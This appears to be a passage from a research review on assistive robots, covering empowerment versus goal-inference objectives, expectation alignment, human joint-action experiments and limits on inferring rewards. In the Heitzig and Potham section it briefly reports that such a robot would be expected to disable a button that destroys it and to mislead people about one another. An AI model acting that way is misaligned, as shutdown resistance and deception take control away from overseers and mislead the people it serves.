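The robots that infer goals fail when they put a block on top of the person's real goal. She then waits beside it, which gives the robot no new information. A robot that increases her empowerment would move the block, but it takes longer because it also clears paths she doesn't need. Empowerment is therefore safer when the designer doesn't know the possible goals, while inference is faster when the robot has a short, correct list of them. Du and colleagues also tested a simplified measure of empowerment, based on how much the possible final states vary, and found that it helped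 people land a simulated spacecraft successfully more often.

Methods for inferring goals have also improved since then. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 11 of 12 users preferred controlling a robot with a new goal-inferring assistant over using either of two other assistants or no assistant. Some complained that one of the other assistants kept interrupting them because it predicted the wrong goal.

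### How empowerment relates to reward

Myers and colleagues use a version called effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. It is the expected sum over time of

γᵗ × I(a_H; s⁺ | s),

where a_H is her action in state s and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. If she uses two doors equally often, her effective empowerment is 1 bit. If she uses the same door nine times in ten, it is 0.47 bits, and if she always uses the same door, it is 0, even if the other one is open.

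The method trains two predictors to pick the state that actually came later from a set of alternatives. One predictor takes the current state and both partners' actions as input, and the other takes only the current state and the robot's action. The difference between their scores estimates how much the person's action changed the chance of that later state. The robot's reward is this difference. Both predictors use successor representations, which are learned summaries of the states that tend to follow from a situation.

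They also prove a link between effective empowerment E and the person's average reward J, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

J ≥ (e/β) × √E.

Here e is about 2.718, and β measures how reliably she chooses better actions. The theorem assumes that

- every way of spreading a fixed amount of reward over the states is equally likely,
- some pair of policies can reach every state,
- the person is noisily rational, and
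- the robot looks far enough ahead.

The first step of the proof is that, over a long enough period, her current action helps predict the future only because it reveals what she is trying to do. Her empowerment therefore can't exceed the information her actions carry about her reward. But a noisily rational person acts almost at random when little is at stake, so her actions are informative only if some of them are worth much more to her than others. So high empowerment guarantees a certain amount of reward.

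This guarantee is weak. Quadrupling her empowerment only doubles the minimum reward. J is also an average over all possible rewards, so a particular person may still do badly. The first assumption is unrealistic too. Under it, an onion on a kitchen counter is as likely to be what she wants as a finished soup. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions would need a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. The designer would have to specify those states.

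*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites the same result to support using empowerment to measure how capable an AI agent is.

In Overcooked, Myers and colleagues paired their robot with a program that imitates people. The table shows the average rewards.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring her reward | Du and colleagues' measure | Random robot |
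|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens, but its competitors were weak. A robot that acted at random did about as well as reward inference in two kitchens and much better in the third. The new method beat the random robot by between 21% and 40%. In one game, its robot waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed its partner's lead, whereas the program of Biswas and colleagues usually chose the recipe first.

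### A test with programmers

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea with people, using an assistant that suggests code. Writing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write it for her and stop when she has a real choice to make. During training, a language model estimates how likely each continuation of a program is. The assistant learns to suggest the longest one whose probability stays above a threshold, which was 1/16 for the assistant that people used.

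Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version limited to short suggestions. They preferred the trained one 78% of the time, accepted 8.1% of its suggestions compared with 6.2% of the untrained version's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long.

People evidently liked an assistant that stopped at suitable points, but the study can't show that empowerment was the best rule for stopping, because the other assistant wasn't trained when to stop. A simulation gives better evidence because it compared the new assistant with assistants trained to stop after a fixed or random length. The new assistant helped a simulated programmer solve more problems than they did.

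User approval is also a poor measure of empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

### When helping one person restricts another

A robot that increases one person's influence can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with boxes in the way. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less influence than she would have with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often each type of assistant disempowered the bystander in 100 random layouts.

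| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stopped on the bystander's goal. Others left her trapped in a corner because freeing her didn't help the user. The goal-inferring assistants often froze her, perhaps because her movements got in the way of the user's goal. The assistants that increased the user's empowerment froze her less often. Their calculations already assumed that she would move at random, so they had less reason to stop her. In these tests, empowerment was no worse for bystanders than goal inference, and it was much better when the assistant was powerful. It still harmed bystanders in at least a quarter of the layouts.

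Yang and colleagues then gave an assistant the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment as its objective. This assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts where the original assistant had disempowered her, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. They weighted the two people equally and note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. Empowerment is measured in bits, but a designer still has to decide how to weigh one person's bits against another's.

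### Which futures count

Empowerment counts every distinguishable future equally, whether or not anyone wants it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person who has four possible goals and three steps to act. One robot blocks all four goals but lets her flip any of seven switches that affect nothing she could want. She can flip one switch or none at each step, so she can produce 8³ = 512 different sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other robot freezes the switches and lets her reach any goal. She can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none. That gives only 13 possible sequences, or 3.7 bits, so a designer who maximises empowerment would choose the first robot.

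Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by how well she could achieve each of many possible goals. If C(g) is the probability that she would achieve goal g if she tried, reduced for delays, her power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

The suggested value, ζ = 2, favours reliable options. Two goals that a person is certain to achieve then give her log₂(2 × 1) = 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give her log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The robot needs a model of how she would act for each goal, but it doesn't need to know which goal she has.

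Because this model includes human error, the robot would avoid overwhelming the person with options and would sometimes ask for confirmation. In one example, she gives the wrong command 10% of the time and the robot asks her to confirm once. A robot that maximises plain empowerment would offer as many options as possible and never ask for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham derive these results from very simple models and have not yet tested them with people. They also expect that the robot, though it would usually let people pause it, would disable a button that destroys it and might mislead people about one another if that helped them achieve more goals.

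They state many of their value judgements openly, as parameters. One parameter, ξ, controls how strongly the robot protects the least powerful person. If four people each have 1 bit of power and ξ = 2, no gain for three of them can make up for the fourth losing her last bit. The designer also has to choose the set of possible goals, and that choice matters even for the glass and the pan.

If the robot waits and takes whatever the person leaves, she can bring about either division of the work, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If the robot always grabs the glass, she can bring about either a finished job or a collision, so her empowerment is still 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham's measure also rates the two robots equally if a collision counts as a possible goal, and they do require every state to belong to some goal. If only the two divisions of the work count as goals, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues'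 version allows, she has 1 bit with the robot that waits and 0 bits with the one that grabs.

Collisions are easy to rule out, but other cases are harder. A robot that only preserves options can treat a commitment as a loss even when the person wants to make it. For example, a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant should not discourage people from having children for that reason.

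### Stating what should happen

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts from what a person expects the robot to do. Each expectation consists of a set of states, a comparison such as "=" or ">", and a number between 0 and 1, which together limit the states' occupancy frequency. This is roughly the share of time the robot spends in those states, with later steps counting for less. "Never hold a glass" means the occupancy frequency of states where the robot holds a glass equals 0. An expectation can therefore express that the person minds the robot touching the glasses, which the person's own term in Zhao and colleagues' composite reward could not.

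The person may still give the robot a reward, partly because a full list of her expectations could be very long. In this theory, she chooses a reward that would make the robot meet her expectations if the world worked as she believes. The reward is misspecified if a policy that is optimal in the robot's more accurate model violates one of those expectations.

The paper proves that sometimes no single reward works in both models. A robot can press one of two switches, and then it can do nothing more. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the person has mixed them up. She would accept only a reward that makes the robot press the switch she believes is safe, which takes it to the unsafe state. Her expectation that the robot ends up in the safe state, however, is correct in both models.

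This example depends on attaching the reward to the robot's actions. If she could reward the safe state, the same reward would work in both models. So the theorem shows that a suitable reward may not exist, but not how often this happens. The problem is probably common when people reward a method instead of a result, and Mechergui and Sreedharan cite evidence that people build their own solutions into the rewards they write. For example, someone who wants no broken glasses might reward the robot for taking the pan, and the robot would keep taking it even after she bought it a better gripper.

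Their robot infers the person's expectations from the reward. It uses her model to find the states that every optimal policy visits, which she may want it to visit, and the states that no optimal policy visits, which she may want it to avoid. It then looks for a plan in its own model that visits all of the first group and none of the second. If there is no such plan, it asks her about the states that prevent one, for example whether it has to avoid a particular state.

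In five kinds of grid world, the largest with more than 120 cells, the robot asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the task, and never broke an expectation. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one, broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, but it could not ask questions. A program always answered the robot's questions correctly, and the robot had an exact copy of the person's mistaken model, which would be very hard to obtain for a real person.

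If the robot's objective is to meet the person's expectations, it doesn't need to know how much each outcome is worth to her unless those expectations conflict. Suppose she expects to come home to an empty dishwasher, but also expects the robot not to touch the glasses in it. The robot can recognise that it can't do both and tell her, but it can't tell from her expectations which one she would rather give up.

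## Whether people pursue the shared score

Researchers still commonly assume that both partners want the highest team reward, as Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) do in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions with pairs of people, mostly in small touch-screen tasks where they can measure how much work each person does.

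### Moving a ball together

Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2019), in *Rationality in Joint Action*, asked whether people minimise their own effort, their partner's or the pair's total. They call minimising the total "coefficiency". Two people stood on opposite sides of a touch screen. One dragged a ball to either of two gaps in a wall across the middle, and the other dragged it from there to the goal. The first person's choice of gap determined how far each of them had to drag the ball.

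Twelve pairs did the task, and another 24 people did both halves alone. The table shows how often they chose the gap in the second column.

| Gap that makes the total path shorter | Choice counted | Two people | One person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nearer gap, which leaves more work to the partner | Nearer gap | 85% | 88% |
| The farther gap, which means more work for the chooser | Farther gap | 97% | 80% |
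| Neither | Farther gap | 79% | 33% |

When the options differed in total path length, all 24 people working in pairs chose the shorter total more than half the time, whether it meant more work for them or for their partner, so the rank-based effect size was 1, the maximum. When the totals were equal, they usually took the longer share themselves. People working alone preferred the nearer gap, so habit doesn't explain this. The results were similar when one person in each pair made all the choices, so the behaviour did not depend on expecting the favour to be returned.

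This is good evidence that people consider their partner, but it doesn't show that they maximise the task score. The ball reached the goal whichever gap they chose, so the choice would not have affected a score that counted delivered balls. The experiment supports a joint reward that also includes both partners' costs.

### How people weigh the two costs

In the ball task, the first person could plan the whole route as if alone and then carry out the first half. Török, Stanciu and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Joint Action Costs*, removed this shortcut by giving each partner a separate circle and square. The first person dragged one shape back to her starting point, and her partner then had to fetch the matching one. She had to add two unconnected distances to find the pair's total.

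The 120 participants chose the lower total 77% of the time. Someone who considered only her own distance would have done so 66% of the time, because the choice with the shorter distance for her often had the lower total too. In the statistical model that best fitted the choices, people gave their own distance a weight of 0.56 and their partner's 0.44. With these weights, a person would drag an object 10 cm farther if it saved her partner more than about 13 cm (10 × 0.56/0.44). The estimates are uncertain enough that the true weights could be equal. In the first five decisions, the weights were 0.73 and 0.27, so she would have dragged the object 10 cm farther only if it saved her partner at least 27 cm.

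The researchers also checked whether people were trying to divide the work equally. In the trials where the fairer choice had the higher total, people still chose the lower total 77% of the time.

Costs of different kinds are harder to add. In experiments for the doctoral thesis *Co-efficiency*, Török (2021) found that when costs differed in kind, people still considered their partner's costs but focused more on their own. This matters for robots, whose costs, such as battery charge and gripper wear, differ in kind from a person's.

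In robotics, Lagomarsino and co-authors cite this work as showing that people with a common objective choose what is most efficient for the pair. But Azaad and Sebanz (2025), in *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action*, point out that a shorter total path also took less time, and that neither partner could start the next trial until both had finished. A participant who cared only about her own time would therefore have made many of the same choices.

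One experiment separated time from effort by letting two people drag objects simultaneously. In one condition, the objects were 0.4 units from a goal that both partners had to use and 0.6 units from a goal that one person could use alone. Working together took less time but required 0.8 units of dragging in total, compared with 0.6 for one person alone. The 20 participants chose to work together about as often as they did when it also required less dragging. They apparently considered distance or time rather than the pair's total effort.

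A second experiment with 24 people found no sign that they were just avoiding work. Their choices did not detectably depend on whether they or their partner would do the job alone. In a third, a tap moved the objects instantly, so distance no longer affected time or effort. People who had to tap the objects themselves still tended to favour the nearer goal, which suggests they were following a rule of thumb.

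Saving time can't explain why people in the ball task took the longer share when both paths had the same total length, so some concern for the partner remains part of the explanation. But the evidence that people calculate and minimise the pair's total effort is weaker than it first appeared.

### When people give up points

People will also accept a lower score to work with someone. Curioni, Voinov and colleagues (2022), in *Human adults prefer to cooperate even when it is costly*, asked participants to clear boxes from a screen by tapping them. Participants could clear all the boxes alone, or split them with a partner and get points only for their own half. If they split the boxes, the two partners had to tap matching boxes at the same time.

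In the first experiment, a round took an average of 1.58 seconds alone and 1.80 seconds together. Working together also earned half as many points per round, so it produced only about 44% as many points per second. People still chose to work together 76% of the time. In another experiment, people had to reach a target score before they could leave, and they chose to work together 75% of the time.

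To check whether the people in pairs had overlooked the drawbacks of working together, the researchers had other people do the task alone, choosing between one hand and two. Using two hands, like working together, halved the points and required simultaneous taps. These participants chose two hands only 28% of the time in one experiment and 35% in another. They evidently understood the trade-off, so the people in pairs probably valued something about working together.

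The size of this preference is harder to judge. The participants' pay didn't depend on their scores, and the partner was standing next to them with nothing else to do. Some may have included the partner just to be polite. They might give up fewer points if the partner were a robot or if the points were worth money.

In *Effort-based decision making in joint action*, Székely, Butterfill and Michael (2024) used a task in which each point raised the chance of a bonus that the participant and her partner would share equally. She first watched her partner press a button repeatedly to earn 1 or 5 points, then did the same without knowing how many presses she needed. In one condition, she knew that whenever one of them could earn 5 points, the other could earn only 1. It then made sense for her to save her effort if her partner had worked hard, and to work hard if he had done little.

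Some participants pursued the shared score, but others matched their partner's effort, which lowered the expected bonus for both. The two groups cancelled out, so in the first experiment people pressed the button an average of 232 times after a hard-working partner and 229 times after a lazy one. Székely and colleagues conclude that some people care about contributing equally even when it loses the team points. They report that a 2020 study by Strachan and Török found people put efficiency before fairness, but in a task that required little effort. Fairness may matter more when the work is tiring.

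Their last experiment comes closest to testing a robot partner. The researchers told 42 people they would play with a person and with a computer, but a program controlled both. Those who had matched the person's effort did not clearly match the computer's. This suggests that people care less about being fair to a machine, but it could also be because the researchers grouped participants by how they behaved with the supposed person. Some would have landed in a group partly by chance, so the group's pattern would be weaker with any second partner. Consistent with this, the group that had responded efficiently also showed its pattern less strongly with the computer.

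### Score and preference with artificial partners

Researchers who build artificial partners usually report the team's score, and some also ask people which partner they prefer. People often prefer the partner with which the team scores higher, as they did in the studies of Fictitious Co-Play and MICoBot.

People may not prefer the higher-scoring teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and have to exchange hints. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), programs that learn by playing had slightly overtaken programs with hand-written rules, but people considered the rule-based ones better teammates. The rule-based programs follow conventions that human players use, so their hints are easier to interpret.

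This doesn't necessarily mean that people care about something besides the score. A program may do well with copies of itself and badly with a person, so someone who only wants to win should prefer a different partner. A better test has the same people play with different partners, then compares the scores they achieve and the ratings they give. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses this design. Each of 94 people played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based program and two with a learned one, and the researchers developed questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) starts with measures computed from games between Hanabi programs, then tests some of the programs with people.

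McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, tested how well a person's score predicts which partner she prefers. Two players collect coins, each of which matches one player's colour. A player gains 1 point for each coin she picks up, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The researchers trained some programs to care only about their own points and others to care about both players' points. They also made some of the programs clumsy by replacing half of their actions.

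People preferred the considerate programs. Of the two selfish programs, they preferred the clumsy one, perhaps because it took fewer of their coins. Their ratings of a program's warmth and competence predicted their preferences better than the score alone. In the last of three studies, 301 people played one round with a program and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The ratings again predicted their choices better than the score did.

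This is weaker evidence against a shared score than it seems, because people could have chosen warm partners just to score well. The players had separate scores, so a considerate partner was valuable to anyone who wanted more points. A round also lasted only a minute, so the ratings may have predicted the program's later behavior better than the points from a single round did.

Few robot studies collect enough data to show whether people pursue the shared score. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of robots that learn from people's feedback. Five measured satisfaction, five measured mental workload, and only one each measured trust and perceived safety. Half the studies had fewer than 25 participants. In the paper's own virtual-reality experiment, feedback that people volunteered was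 a better reflection of how safe they felt than feedback the system requested. Even when researchers measure satisfaction separately from the score, the timing of their questions can therefore affect the result.

### Three reasons for a lower score

Suppose a person keeps reaching for the glass, even though the team would score more if she took the pan. She may have another goal, such as handling the glass herself. She may want the highest score but wrongly believe that the robot will drop the glass. Or she may know that the pan is better but reach for the glass out of habit. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

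| Change | She has another goal | She is mistaken about the task | She plans imperfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show her that the robot can handle the glass | Still takes the glass | Switches to the pan | May still take the glass |
| Give her more time and a reminder of the best plan | Still takes the glass | Still takes the glass if she distrusts the plan | Takes the pan more often |
| Make the glass more tiring to handle, with the score unchanged | Takes the glass less often | No change | No consistent change |

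The table assumes that only one explanation applies, but in practice a person may have a favourite job and also misjudge the robot.

Some experiments make one explanation more likely than the others. Nikolaidis and colleagues let people discover the true payoffs by watching the robot fail, so their experiment could identify mistakes about the task. The two-handed condition of Curioni and colleagues suggests that people had a goal besides the score, since they avoided the same loss of points when they had no partner. Imperfect planning most likely explains why people in Azaad and Sebanz's study favoured the nearer goal even though distance carried no penalty.

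Székely and colleagues' results are harder to classify. They excluded participants who did not understand what their partner believed about the rewards, so a misunderstanding is less likely. But when the researchers described two imaginary partners, even participants who had matched effort tended to say that maximising the team's reward was the right choice. These participants either valued equal effort without endorsing it or copied their partner without thinking.

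Partners may also fail to agree on a plan that both would accept. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* describes a repeated game in which a person and a robot do well by taking turns to collect the squares. The paper reports that among pairs in which the person proposed this plan, 23 of 28 eventually followed it when the robot sent messages, compared with three of eight when it did not. Better communication seems to have solved much of the problem, although eight pairs is a very small sample. It might not have helped with two of the people in the silent condition, who proposed taking turns and then refused to give the robot its turn.

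The hidden-utility self-play study can't distinguish between the explanations in this way. Its program worked better with people who used tomatoes, whether they liked tomatoes or hadn't noticed that onions scored more.

### What the joint reward has to include

The task score alone is a reasonable joint reward when the work is light and the person has no preference about who does it. It leaves out the costs that people considered in the ball task and the value they seem to place on working together. A robot that maximises this score may clear the table alone even when the person wants to help.

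An assistance game can account for motives other than raising the shared score, such as a wish to contribute equally, if the designer includes them in the list of possible rewards. To represent that wish, the state must also record how much work each partner has done. A list based on human pairs could be wrong if people treat machines differently from other people.

The finding that people add up weighted costs gives the composite reward some support. However, Zhao and colleagues assume that the person gives the robot's own term full weight. People gave slightly less weight to another person's costs than to their own, and none of these experiments measured how much people care about wear on a robot's gripper. Zhao and colleagues' formula also can't represent a person's enjoyment of doing a job with the robot.

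A robot that keeps the two rewards separate can allow for the differences between people that Székely and colleagues found. It would need to practise with some partners who match its effort, as well as some who like tomatoes. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment doesn't need such a range of partners, but it has no particular reason to join in when she would like company.

An experiment could distinguish between these rewards by changing the person's own effort while keeping the team's score the same. The ball task did part of this when both paths had the same total length, but the partner's effort changed too. With a robot, a designer could hold the number of dishes, the finishing time and the robot's own work constant, and vary only how far the person has to bend. If she cares only about the task score, her choices should not change. If they do change, the designer can offer more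 points for the tiring job until she takes it half the time. If that takes 2 extra points, she values avoiding the additional bending at about 2 points, and a composite reward should subtract that amount.

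## Whether a person's reward can be stated or recovered

Offering a person extra points for a tiring job measures how much she dislikes the bending it involves only if her choices follow from what she wants. If she avoids the job out of habit, the 2 extra points measure the strength of the habit. To infer her reward from her actions, a robot also has to know how she chooses actions based on a reward, and it can't observe that either.

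### Many explanations for one choice

Suppose a person always takes the glass and leaves the pan. Each row of the table gives a reward and a decision rule that together explain this behavior.

| How she decides | Reward for the glass | Reward for the pan | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the item with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Leave her the glass |
| Takes the item with the lower reward | 0 | 1 | Leave her the pan |
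| Takes the glass out of habit | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three explanations predict the same action every time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that for any behavior and any reward, some decision rule produces that behavior from that reward. The proof is short because the rule can ignore the reward, as the habit does. The result holds even if the robot already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would not help.

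The second row looks absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any full explanation has to generate her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than one for the behaviour alone. The habit is close to that minimum because it adds only a reward of zero to the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the decision rule also takes very little code, so "she wants the glass and chooses well" is about as simple as "she wants to avoid the glass and chooses as badly as possible."

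The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer than the habit, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but do not prove it. They conclude that a robot can't learn rewards from observation alone and also needs normative assumptions, which describe what people want or what counts as choosing sensibly. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational. For example, we assume that a person who swears after dropping a glass didn't want to drop it. A robot with good assumptions may still infer rewards well, but its answer depends partly on what its designer assumed.

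Hidden-utility self-play relies on a related lemma, that any fixed way of acting is optimal under some hidden reward. The lemma fixes the decision rule and lets only the reward vary. Armstrong and Mindermann use a simple reward of this kind, which is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else. It fits someone who takes the glass on weekdays and the pan at weekends as easily as someone who always takes the glass. But it doesn't predict what she would do with a wok if nobody has seen her with one. If the designer allows only rewards that depend on an item's weight and fragility, her behaviour can prove the designer wrong, which is impossible when every reward is allowed.

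### When the robot knows how she decides

Even if the robot knows that the person is noisily rational and knows her discount factor γ, her reward is still ambiguous. For example, suppose she puts away a glass by picking it up from the rack and then putting it in the cupboard. If γ = 0.9, the two rewards in this table lead to exactly the same behaviour.

| What she does | She wants it put away | She likes picking it up |
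|---|---|---|
| Leaves the glass in the rack | 0 | 0 |
| Picks it up | 0 | 4.5 |
| Keeps holding it | 0 | −0.5 |
| Puts it back in the rack | 0 | −5 |
| Puts it in the cupboard | 5 | 0 |

From the rack, the whole job is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 if she wants the glass put away, and 4.5 + 0 = 4.5 if she likes picking it up. The differences in value between her options at each step are also the same in both cases, so she would make the same mistakes equally often.

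The right-hand column comes from adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. Here Φ is 5 while she holds the glass and 0 otherwise, but any function of the state would preserve her behaviour. Over the whole job, these additions, called potential shaping, cancel out except for a term that depends on where she started, which she can't change. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines a reward over states and actions only up to such additions, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general states and actions, including continuous ones such as the position of an arm. Behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards for situations that never arise.

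Whether she wants the glass put away or likes picking it up matters when the robot can do something new, such as moving the glass from the rack to the cupboard by itself. She would probably welcome that in the first case but not in the second. The difference doesn't matter if the robot only has to predict what she will do in the same kitchen. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar distinction between using a reward only to imitate someone, which doesn't require the true reward, and learning what she wants, which does.

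Combining observations from several environments reduces the ambiguity about a person's reward, according to Skalse and Abate, who cite a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues. For example, in a kitchen where the whole rack fitted into the cupboard, someone who only wanted the glasses put away would slide the rack in, while someone who liked picking up the glasses would still unload them one by one.

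### When she does not know what she wants

An assistance game assumes that the person knows θ. Chan (2017), in *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, drops this assumption. Neither player knows θ at the start, and only the person sees the reward after each step. She has to find out what she likes by trying things, and the robot has to learn it from what she does next.

In Chan's example, a person drinks either tea or coffee every morning. One drink is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and either is equally likely to be the one she prefers. The robot can make a drink before she wakes up or let her make her own, which reduces her reward by 0.1. If she knows her taste, the robot should watch what she makes on the first day and make the same drink from then on. If she doesn't, her first choice is a guess, and a robot that copies it may keep serving her the wrong drink. The table shows the average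 total reward over 15 days.

| Does she know her taste at the start? | What the robot does | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Watches once, then copies her | 14.9 |
| No | Watches once, then copies her | 7.4 |
| No | Never makes a drink | 13.0 |
| No | Makes either drink, watches her the next day, then copies her | 14.4 |

The robot in the last row doesn't know which drink is better, but its choice is useful because she learns from tasting the drink. Other people need more help. Someone who expects to dislike both drinks may stick with the first one she tries, so the robot should make each drink once before it lets her choose. If she picks her favourite only 80% of the time, it should watch her for at least two days.

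Planning is harder in this game than in an assistance game, where the robot needs only the current state and its belief about θ. Here the robot must also track what the human has found out so far. Chan shows that the robot's problem is still an ordinary POMDP if the designer fixes a model of how she learns and remembers.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea using a multi-armed bandit, which is a repeated choice between options with unknown average rewards. In each round of the paper's version, the person suggests an option, the robot chooses that option or another, and only she sees the reward. If she already knows which option is best and suggests it most often, the robot can follow her most frequent suggestion and lose only a finite amount of reward in total, however long the game lasts. If she is still learning, the same robot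 can get stuck on a worse option. She suggests the best option she has seen so far, the robot keeps choosing it, and she never finds out that another is better.

The robot can avoid this without seeing any rewards. It tries every option occasionally, and less often as time goes on, and otherwise follows her most frequent suggestion. If she most often suggests the option with the best average reward so far, the share of bad choices falls towards zero.

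A person who learns badly by herself may still be easy for a robot to help. Suppose each option gives a reward of 1 or 0, and she repeats an option after a 1 and switches after a 0. Alone, she would keep choosing badly a fixed share of the time. But if she suggests options to the robot, it can always infer the last reward from her next suggestion, so it can learn as well as if it had seen the rewards itself.

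Chan and colleagues tested robots in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward compared with no help.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot knows how she learns | Robot assumes she already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a 1, switches after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
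| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

They also tested two other kinds of learner. The robot that assumed the learner already knew the best option helped only one of the five. The results show that a robot may do harm if it treats someone's early choices as settled preferences. All the learners were simple programs, so the results don't show how large the effect would be with people.

*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) adds a person who avoids risk to the assistive bandit setting and lets the robot see the rewards. The robot treats her caution as a bias and corrects for it. But someone who misjudges risks may make exactly the same choices as someone who judges them correctly and dislikes them. Her choices can't settle whether the robot should overrule her, which is a normative question.

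### When the robot's list leaves something out

Robots that learn rewards usually start from a list of features, such as the tilt of a cup or its distance from a laptop, and learn a weight for each. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies what happens when a person has trouble paying attention to all of them. For example, a person shows a robot arm how to carry coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from the laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

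In their model, the probability that she demonstrates a particular path is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ),

where φᵢ is the total of feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much she cares about it and βᵢ is how much attention she paid to it. The demonstrations can reveal only the product βᵢθᵢ. A weight of 4 with an attention of 0.5 looks the same as a weight of 1 with an attention of 2, and if βᵢ is 0, every weight fits equally well.

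The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It judges how much is a lot by comparing the demonstrations with simulated ones in which the demonstrator did or didn't attend to the feature. It then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind.

In a test with twelve people and a real robot arm, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test paths. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without saying why, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it would do. But only the robot that named the feature gave that feature extra weight in the new demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting in all three conditions,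 the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit seems to come from this weighting, which depends on knowing what people were paying attention to. Naming the feature is still useful, because otherwise the robot would have to guess what that was.

Giving more demonstrations is also more work for someone who found the first ones difficult. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two paths and asks which she prefers. It starts with a belief over many possible sets of weights. It keeps what it learned about the features she demonstrated well, but discards the misleading evidence about those she neglected and starts again on them. It then picks the pair of paths for which her answer should most reduce its uncertainty.

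In simulations, this robot's paths earned 13.0% more true reward after five questions than those of a standard robot that also chose informative questions, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. In a study with 12 people, both the new starting belief and telling people which feature to focus on significantly improved the learned reward. The explanations also reduced people's workload.

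In simulations where people had neglected only one feature, however, the robot that asked them to focus on that feature improved at first and then got worse. Its questions taught it about the laptop but not how to balance the laptop against everything else. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature.

In both studies, the researchers told participants which goals to pursue, and all of these goals were on the robot's list. A person's private wish might never be on that list. In the simulations with extra objects, a language model decided which features a "typical human would consider necessary" and was told to leave out any doubtful ones. If a person didn't want a cup of coffee carried over her apple, the robot would have been unlikely to ask about it, because the wish is unusual.

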